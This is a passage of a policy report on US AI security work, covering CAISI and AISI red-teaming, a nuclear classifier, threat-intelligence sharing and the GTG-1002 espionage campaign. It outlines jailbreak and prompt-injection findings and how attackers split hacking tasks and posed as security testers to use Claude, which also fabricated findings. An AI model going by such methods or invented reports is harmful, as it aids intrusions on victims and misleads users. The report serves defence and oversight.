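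Repeated flags also help identify dangerous users. Under the original assumptions, a flag is 95 times as likely in a concerning conversation as in a harmless one. If one account in 100,000 belongs to someone dangerous, and each flag is independent of the last, the odds that a flagged account is dangerous are about 1 to 1,000 after one flag, 1 to 11 after two, and nearly 9 to 1 in favour after three. In practice, flags aren't independent. A historian who writes about the Manhattan Project may set off the classifier every day for the same innocent reason. In such cases, reading several conversations together, as Anthropic's second tool does, is more useful than counting flags.

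A test with 300 prompts can't settle much of this. It can expose a bad classifier: one that missed half the concerning prompts would almost certainly have shown it over 220 tries. If the prompts had been a random sample of real queries, the true detection rate would probably lie somewhere between 91% and 97%. For false alarms, there were only about 80 chances to see one. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations would still get through 80 of them without a mistake quite often, since

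0.99^80 ≈ 0.45.

So the perfect score doesn't rule out the 1% false-alarm rate in the example. Even a rate of 3.7% would produce a test with no false alarms about one time in twenty. In the first example, where false alarms could come from any conversation, the partners would have needed about 300,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm to be reasonably sure that at least half the flags were real. That is too many for NNSA staff to check by hand.

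The test prompts were also synthetic rather than a sample of real queries, a weakness that a larger test would not have fixed. Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples and built the classifier from NNSA's indicators, so anything the agency had overlooked was probably missing from both. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. The announcement does not make clear whether the prompts behind the final scores had also been used in earlier rounds of adjustment. If they had, the scores would somewhat overstate the classifier's performance. Anthropic did call the results preliminary.

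### Whether other companies use it

Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the classifier. There seems to be no public record of another company doing so. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, which describes its work on nuclear threats, links to a news story about the classifier but names no company that has adopted it. The forum has experts review material on this subject before publishing it, to avoid spreading dangerous information, so a company could be using the classifier without the public knowing.

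It may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. The approach Anthropic called a blueprint involves working with NNSA, and the agency would have to find staff to check another company's labels. This kind of classifier also protects only models that run on the company's own computers, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the classifier.

### Is there a threat to detect?

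Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, has questioned both the premise of this kind of work and the access it gives companies. She discusses AI and nuclear secrets at length in the institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which she co-wrote. It deals mainly with using AI to speed up reactor licensing, but several of its arguments are relevant to the classifier.

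Khlaaf and her co-author argue that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data absorbs that data and, potentially, some nuclear capability. If capability comes from the data, a model trained without any secrets may have little dangerous information to reveal. A year of red-teaming that found nothing dangerous would then reflect what the training data lacked, and wouldn't show that the safeguards worked or that the testers' questions were thorough. Since NNSA's findings are secret, outsiders can't check whether this is what happened.

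The Phillips case counts against the strong version of this argument, because Phillips had no secret data either. But he produced a paper design, and a weapon also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build frontier models, accepts in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) that physical barriers and long-established security rules "substantially mitigate" the risk that AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities, more so than in biology or cybersecurity. It still thinks companies should assess the risk in advance.

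Anthropic gave a similar reason for acting early, saying in its announcement that models are becoming more capable and that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high. This is a reasonable case for having a classifier ready before anyone needs it, especially as the agency's list took a year to produce. Anthropic has published no evidence that Claude could have helped anybody build a bomb.

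Khlaaf objects to giving AI companies access to nuclear secrets on the grounds that they lack the expertise to recognise such secrets or manage their misuse, and that outsiders can sometimes extract a model's training data by studying its outputs. She and her co-author apply this to OpenAI's partnership with the national laboratories, which they say would require the government to give OpenAI sensitive nuclear information, either as training data or as input. The objection applies less to the classifier because, by Anthropic's account, NNSA shared only what it had prepared for that purpose and kept the classified material. It applies more strongly where a laboratory wants a company's model to work on the secrets themselves.

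*Fission for Algorithms* also argues that attackers can bypass any guardrail a company adds to a model. CAISI and AISI spent much of 2025 trying to bypass such guardrails.

### CAISI and AISI attack the safeguards

After tests in late 2024, the institutes reported how easily they had broken Claude's safeguards, and the companies had little time to respond before release. By 2025, the institutes were testing safeguards repeatedly while the companies repaired them. Anthropic and OpenAI both described this work on 12 September 2025.

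Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) discusses Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. Both institutes tested several versions, including on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. Anthropic gave them models with protections ranging from none to the full set, so they could start with an easy target and work up to the fully protected model. Anthropic also shared the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses, the detailed rules on what Claude may not discuss, and live access to the classifiers' scores for each attempt. At critical times, the testers and Anthropic's engineers were in contact every day.

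This is far deeper access than sceptics in 2024 thought AISI had been given for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers found that instructions planted in an input could mislead the classifiers, a weakness known as prompt injection, and that the classifiers missed some harmful requests in disguised form. They also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. Anthropic patched the prompt-injection flaws and improved its detection of disguised requests. It redesigned the structure of its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking that method alone would not have stopped others like it. The institutes had also begun to automate the search for jailbreaks, and Anthropic was still using the latest result to make improvements when it published its account.

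OpenAI worked with the two institutes on different problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in July, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer and visits websites on a person's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

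CAISI at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. Its staff then found that combining the flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents could defeat those protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. An ordinary software tester might have stopped at the first conclusion, and an AI specialist might have missed the software flaws. CAISI had people who knew both fields, and they used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.

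AISI's work with OpenAI was about biological weapons, and it continued from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the AI models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. OpenAI switched off particular safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately. The teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, including ways for harmful material to pass through the product unchecked. In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules, and gave its classifiers extra training.

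OpenAI had also turned off account bans for the testers, so unlike a real attacker, they could fail as often as they liked. According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary user would probably lose the account first. This is a partial answer to Khlaaf. AISI could still get through, but only slowly and conspicuously. Someone who spread the attempts over many accounts would be harder to spot.

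Most of what the public knows about these tests comes from the companies that were tested, though the testers endorsed their accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it in-depth access, including to non-public tools. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research and evaluations with "concrete security improvements". But neither notice gives any measurements. The published results of the 2024 tests showed how often a jailbroken Sonnet complied with harmful requests, but there is no comparable figure here for how often the attacks worked before and after the repairs. The institutes have good reason to keep the attacks secret, but publishing success rates would let outsiders judge the progress without helping attackers much.

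### The institute becomes CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute did some of this work under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

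The statement changed CAISI's tasks less than his words suggested. The Commerce Department kept CAISI in much the same role that Biden's memorandum had given it, as the industry's main contact in government and the leader of voluntary, unclassified testing. CAISI would now concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation of American technology that the department considered burdensome.

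Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a change of priorities, from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, thought the institute's core mission continued under another name, with support from both parties. The testing of American models that summer fits MacKenzie's reading better, since CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent only weeks after the announcement and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in force. Carvao's reading fits the international work better. If officials read the word "demonstrable" strictly, CAISI could also have trouble justifying research on a danger that no model has yet shown, such as an agent that evades its operators.

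### What the AI Action Plan asks of CAISI

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policy recommendations on subjects from power lines to export controls. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), strongly suggests that the Trump administration wanted government testing to continue. It recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

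The plan justifies testing American models partly as a way to anticipate foreign ones. Because the United States leads in AI, the dangers that appear in its models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will have later. On this view, the government can learn what to prepare for by testing Claude or GPT, regardless of how well the company's own safeguards work. The plan also calls for CAISI to compare American and foreign systems, and to look for vulnerabilities and malicious behaviour in foreign AI that American businesses and critical infrastructure use.

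Several of the other recommendations are meant to keep the tests useful. CAISI would work with national-security agencies and research institutions to build and update evaluations. Federal agencies, including CAISI, would prioritise recruiting leading AI researchers. CAISI would also bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Under another recommendation, CAISI, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies would help developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders. CAISI later cited its task of protecting developers when it publicised the work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

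These were recommendations that set no deadline for CAISI's evaluations and did not require companies to take part. The law firm Steptoe noted that CAISI cannot issue regulations, although its findings might prompt regulators to use their existing powers.

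## 2025 to 2026: sharing what companies learn about attackers

The classifiers and jailbreak tests of 2025 dealt with whether a model should answer a request and whether someone could trick it into answering. AI companies also employ investigators who study the people making the requests. They produce threat intelligence, which is evidence about particular attackers, their methods and their targets. A company can use it to ban the attackers, but victims, rival AI companies and government agencies often need it more.

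### How a threat-intelligence team works

An investigation usually starts with something odd in the usage records. A classifier may have flagged a conversation, or an account may be sending several requests a second for hours, faster than anyone could type. Neither is strong evidence of an attack, because firms that break into their clients' systems to test their defences use models in much the same way as criminals do. Investigators therefore read more of the account's history to see whether the work has a lawful explanation.

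The investigators then look for the same people's other accounts, since anyone who expects a ban will open several. The accounts may share payment details, internet addresses, working hours or identical prompts. Each link is weak evidence alone (thousands of strangers can share an address through the same privacy service, for example), but several together can be convincing. Grouping the accounts also lets investigators see the whole job when an attacker has split it into harmless-looking parts.

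Deciding who is behind the accounts, known as attribution, is harder because an AI company can read an attacker's instructions but may not know who is paying for the work. Investigators compare the attackers' targets, tools and language with those of known groups, and use a label for the attackers until they can identify them.

The team also has to decide when to ban the accounts. An immediate ban may stop a break-in, but it warns the attackers, who can move to new accounts or another company's model. If the team waits, it learns more, but the attackers carry on. Victims need to hear about the attack quickly because they may not know anyone has broken in. Agencies need details they can act on, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. The company normally publishes its report last and leaves out some of those details to protect victims and keep attackers from learning how it caught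 them.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September of that year. It targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, and confirmed that a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

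The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They wrote software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave these to several copies of Claude, so that no copy saw the whole plan. They hacked mostly with free, widely available security tools, which their own code connected to Claude.

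A person chose the target. Claude then mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit one, and reported its findings. After a person approved the break-in, Claude carried it out, collected passwords, and tried them on other systems. In one example, it copied a database of user accounts, created a hidden account for later access, and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Then a person approved what to take away. Claude kept notes throughout. Anthropic also saw signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams for longer operations.

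Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop this, because each job looked legitimate. The attackers' sustained activity exposed them. At its peak, the campaign involved thousands of requests, several per second, and Claude was reading far more data than it wrote. Anthropic took this as evidence that the model was processing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It did not name the authorities or say when it first contacted them, so outsiders can't tell how long a victim may have waited for a warning. Anthropic told the public about the campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. By then it had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and was prototyping a system to spot autonomous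 attacks early.

The 13-page report explains how the attackers worked and how long people and Claude spent on some tasks. It contains no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations could search for on their own networks. It also gives no evidence for the attribution to China.

### What outside researchers doubted

Martin Zugec, of the security company Bitdefender, told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get models to follow instructions so well when everyone else found them frustrating to use.

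They had good reason to question Anthropic's most quoted figure, that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It also gave timings for one break-in: one to four hours of work by Claude, and two to ten minutes by a person. At most, the person's share of the time was

10 ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 14%,

which is roughly consistent with the claim. But those minutes cover only reading Claude's findings and approving the next step. They leave out the work of building the software that ran the attack, which may have taken skilled people months. A share of the work also isn't a success rate. If Claude ran a thousand useless scans, they would count towards its share.

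The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a statement in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. In the full report, Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. This partly answers Tentler's criticism, since the attackers had some of the same trouble with Claude as everyone else. Zugec's criticism remains unanswered, because although Anthropic had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, a bank outside that group couldn't use the report to find out whether it had been a victim too.

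Later evidence makes it more plausible that attackers can get this kind of help from a model. Dragos analysts studied the Monterrey attack using the attacker's own files, so their findings don't depend on an AI company's account of what Claude did. However, the findings don't confirm that GTG-1002 worked for China or that Claude did 80 to 90% of the group's work.

Anthropic has continued to publish such reports. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, lists 37 GTG labels under a report on misuse that Anthropic published in September 2026.

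### Teams at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's investigators do similar work and have reported on banned groups since February 2024. They wrote the first report with Microsoft, about five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft was already tracking the groups, and OpenAI could close their accounts.

Google and Microsoft can follow attackers well beyond their AI products because they also run email, cloud and security businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI see much less outside their own products. Google's Threat Intelligence Group includes investigators from Mandiant, a firm that victims hire after a break-in, so Google may see both what attackers asked its Gemini model and what they later did on a victim's network. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit takes attackers to court. In December 2024, Microsoft sued people who had used stolen customer credentials to get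 past the safeguards on its AI services.

### Sharing among AI companies

After an attack like the one in Monterrey, which involved both Claude and GPT, competing AI companies need a way to compare records. They can exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported in March 2025 that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers on what it should cover.

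Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data;
- threats to models, meaning attempts to get into them without permission or to manipulate them, with details of the attackers and their methods;
- worrying abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control.

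Companies can therefore warn one another about a new jailbreak or an attempt to steal a model. The agreement is less clear about the use of a model to attack a third party. The role-play in the GTG-1002 campaign could count as manipulating Claude, so a company could share it as a jailbreak. But the published description doesn't mention sharing victims' names or identifying banned users so that rivals can look for them.

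The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to write guidance on how models should answer biology and cybersecurity questions when the answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The exchange is confidential, and the forum planned to try it with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. xAI, which makes Grok, is not on Meserole's list. The forum did not publish how many warnings members had exchanged or whether any had led to a ban, so it is hard to judge how useful the agreement has been against real attackers.

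Companies seem to have also started using the forum to protect their products. In a distillation attack, someone sends a model many questions and trains a rival model on the answers, copying some of its abilities without paying to develop them. According to *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, news emerged in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to counter Chinese distillation. They were sharing detection methods and information about customers who had broken their terms of service.

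This work has a security purpose, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It also protects the companies from competitors, which creates a legal risk. If three leading suppliers share information about a customer and then all refuse to serve it, the customer might accuse them of an illegal boycott. MeriTalk described a bill introduced in October 2026 that would have NIST and industry agree on a definition of distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them. A definition could help distinguish an attack from ordinary heavy use.

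### Sharing with the government

CISA has run the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative since 2021. Companies and agencies use it to exchange information about attacks and plan how to respond. In January 2025 the collaborative published an AI playbook, after two practice exercises and with advice from about 150 specialists. The playbook has checklists of what a company should report about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one. It also explains how CISA then checks the information, combines it with what others have sent, and warns those who need to know. Companies can specify how widely CISA may share their information. Using the playbook is voluntary, and reporting doesn't oblige CISA to give the company secret information in return.

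Much depends on whether CISA has the staff to do this work. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), published in May, reported that former officials were worried. One of them, Michael Daniel, said CISA would normally tell policymakers how threats were changing but lacked "the bench strength" to take part. Daniel coordinated cybersecurity in President Obama's White House and now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. The White House later set up a task force on AI, and Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) noted that CISA was missing from public discussion of it. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with the operators of power, water and other essential services as a result. CISA does still work on AI, and it helps run a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws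 that AI discovers.

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023, within the office that works with private companies, and renamed it in 2026. The centre publishes advice on protecting AI systems and can draw on the agency's knowledge of foreign hackers. It is therefore the more natural partner in a case like GTG-1002, where a company has the attackers' prompts but needs to know who sent them. It is less suited to warning thousands of small organisations, because much of what the NSA knows is classified.

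The AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a dedicated AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center for this purpose. Similar centres already serve industries such as finance, health care and water. WaterISAC, which sent out the notice about Monterrey, is the water industry's centre. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director to set up the AI centre. Six months later, a senior CISA official, Nick Andersen, said it was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He gave no launch date. Officials were still debating how to divide the leadership between government and industry, and didn't want to duplicate what companies already had. There seems to be no public record of the centre opening since.

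As of early December 2026, AI companies have a working arrangement among themselves and can approach CISA, the NSA or law enforcement separately, but no shared centre combines their evidence with the government's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes contact with government that can be as informal as a company briefing an agency on a new threat or early results from its red team. These briefings can be quick and frank, but they depend on people knowing whom to call.

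Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, has suggested a more formal arrangement in which the government would classify AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. Johnson (2026) reported in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* that this status can bring real-time threat intelligence and free help after attacks. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expected agencies to fight over who would lead.

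A reporting requirement is also coming, but it may not cover cases like GTG-1002. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), a rule expected to take effect in early 2027 would require most larger companies in 16 critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Because the rule covers attacks on the reporting company itself, a bank that GTG-1002 had broken into might have to report the break-in, but Anthropic, which had seen its customer attack the bank, apparently would not.

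### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that shares what it knows about an attacker faces legal risks. A customer might sue over the disclosure, wiretap laws may limit how the company monitors traffic, and competitors or prosecutors could see an exchange between rivals as collusion. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to address these worries. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or one another. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that it covers some defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance rules. Information given to the government is also exempt from public-records requests, and companies keep legal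 privilege over what they share, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

Sharing is voluntary, and a company that receives a warning has no duty to act on it. The protections apply only to information about cyber threats and defences, and only if the company meets the Act's conditions. A company that told a rival about a user seeking help with a pathogen would probably need another legal basis, even though the Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers biological dangers. Distillation is a borderline case. Daniel told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but said the Act would benefit from mentioning distillation attacks.

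Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, and has since extended it only for short periods.

| Dates | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another short extension |

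The ten-day GTG-1002 investigation began in mid-September, so it would have ended in the last week of the month, just before the Act first lapsed. Anthropic's first exchanges with the authorities probably took place while the Act still applied, but any in October came after it had lapsed. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the law President Trump signed on 3 February 2026 restored the Act retroactively to the original expiry date. That helped companies that had kept sharing information during the lapse, though they could not have counted on it at the time.

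A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* noted that companies could continue without the Act's protections, and many evidently did. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations that were considering it. That could matter more for AI than for older industries, because AI companies are still setting up their channels for sharing.

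CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the administration's approach to AI threats relies heavily on the cooperation the Act makes possible. It cites the GTG-1002 attack, which the company detected through its own monitoring. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035, add a definition of AI, and require the government to be able to share warnings in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked Congress to keep those provisions. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a combined funding bill that may include the defence bill (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). Unless Congress passes an extension, the Act will lapse again after 11 December.

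### Privacy and free speech

Civil-liberties groups objected to the Act from the start, and Senator Ron Wyden called it "a surveillance bill by another name". The government often needs a warrant or other legal order to demand a customer's data, but an agency may not need to go to a judge if a company can hand over the data voluntarily without facing a lawsuit. The agency can also use the data to investigate some serious crimes unrelated to hacking.

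Defenders reply that the Act limits what companies can share. Before sharing a threat indicator, a company must remove personal information that it knows isn't directly related to the threat. This is a good answer for server addresses and malware, because investigators can use them without learning much about innocent people.

It is weaker for AI chats. A prompt can be both evidence of an attack and a record of someone's thoughts, and the most useful evidence may be in the person's own words. False alarms also do more harm once information leaves the company, because someone wrongly suspected could end up in a government file rather than just lose an account. The GTG-1002 attackers pretended to be security testers, so real testers are among the people a company is most likely to suspect wrongly. More than two dozen groups told Congress in November 2026 that AI makes it cheaper and easier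 for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. Their letter was about a different law, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, but the concern applies equally to chat records.

Companies can reduce the risk by sharing an attacker's method instead of the conversation. A description of the fake-tester trick would help another developer recognise it without exposing anyone's chats. Anthropic and NNSA similarly avoided exposing chats by using synthetic prompts to build the nuclear classifier. But to help identify a particular attacker, a company has to share details about the person, and users mostly have to trust that it has the right one.

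Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has held up a long extension because he wants to attach an amendment that would make it illegal for the government to press social-media companies to restrict what people say. He is angry about CISA's past efforts to influence how platforms handled posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, told Roll Call that Paul was confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same initials.

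Peters is right that sharing server addresses has little to do with moderating posts. But if an AI company banned a user after a tip from an agency, and the user had only been asking about a sensitive subject, the ban could raise a question like Paul's. Paul's amendment might offer some protection in such a case, but for now his opposition has left the whole Act temporary, including its privacy conditions.

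## 2026: testing agreements and the NSA benchmark

### The May agreements

Companies and agencies usually exchange threat intelligence after someone has misused a model. In 2026 the government also expanded its testing of models before release. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the AI Action Plan and instructions from the Commerce Secretary. All five companies agreed to let CAISI test their models before and after release. Meta and Amazon, which also build frontier models, were not among them.

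NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed. Officials from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This could fix a weakness of the 2024 o1 test, in which NSA experts could comment only on how the model handled public puzzles. On a classified system, they could give a model tasks based on what they know about foreign hackers. NIST did not say whether anyone had done this.

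By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The number is hard to interpret because NIST gave no breakdown. An evaluation could mean weeks of expert work on a new model or a short automated test of an old one.

The companies had more than one reason to sign. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI had technical, scientific and national-security expertise that complemented the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that AI companies also wanted to avoid "more draconian steps". A day before the announcement, news organisations had reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of new models.

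The agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how long CAISI gets with each model, whether a company must respond to what it finds, or who decides what to publish. Later in May, the announcement of the agreements disappeared from a government website. Reuters reported, in a story carried by ARY News (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*), that the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's home page. Officials gave no reason, and CAISI seems to have continued testing.

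### Money, staff and legal standing

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million. That was the usual $10 million from Congress plus half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. Britain's AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press left out the loan and put CAISI's budget at an eighth of AISI's. Both comparisons imply that AISI gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

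CAISI's staff have a strong reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But Transformer pointed out that the safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or found things that the companies could not publish. Still, those reports contain no evidence that CAISI's tests made the models safer.

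No law sets out CAISI's tasks, and neither companies nor other agencies have to act on its advice. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee worked on in late June, would write CAISI's existing role into law and allow the center up to $20 million a year. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private organisations to audit AI models. Neither had passed by July.

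A legal basis would make CAISI harder to abolish and might help it recruit. It would not by itself give CAISI power over companies, and AISI has no such power either. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence because it has closer ties to the rest of its government. For example, AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to its systems. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the department did so after Anthropic refused to lower Claude's guardrails on autonomous weapons. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth outlined a six-month period for government bodies to stop using Anthropic's products. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian".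 Two lawsuits were still unresolved in early May, when CAISI announced Anthropic's renegotiated agreement.

The government's dispute with Anthropic was about what the military could do with Claude. It had little to do with whether Claude was safe to release, so in principle CAISI could keep testing Anthropic's models, and it did. But the dispute seems to have affected who ran CAISI.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director. Burns moved across the country and gave up his shares in Anthropic to take the job. He was out after four days. According to Tom's Hardware, the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's account, which was that it had decided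 on someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining. Only the Post's account explains why the department changed its mind so quickly.

The decision reflects a reasonable concern that a director might go easy on a former employer's models. Burns had dealt with the financial conflict by giving up his shares, and CAISI could have kept him away from tests of Claude. If a past job at Anthropic rules someone out altogether, CAISI will struggle to hire, because most people who know how to build frontier models learned how at one of the companies it tests.

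Fall resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily and was still doing both jobs in November. By then, the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two unnamed former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that AI companies dislike. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money.

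### What section 3 of the order provides

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was a milder version of an earlier plan. A draft that CyberScoop (2026) described in May would have given the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models. Trump postponed the signing hours before the White House was due to announce it. The final version allows up to 30 days.

Section 3 gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA's director and CISA's director until 1 August to set up the new arrangements. They had to consult White House officials and NIST. The Brennan Center, a legal research group, doubted that CISA could do its share, because the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

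The officials first had to develop the classified hacking benchmark and choose the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the "determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and Defense Department officials. In the White House text, "determination" could mean either the choice of the threshold or a decision about a particular model. IAPS, a policy institute, reads it as the power to decide which models are covered. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

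The tests deal only with hacking, so they would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The government would still have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine that model.

The officials also had to design the voluntary framework for giving the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Under it, a developer can first ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold, and developers and officials can choose the trusted partners together.

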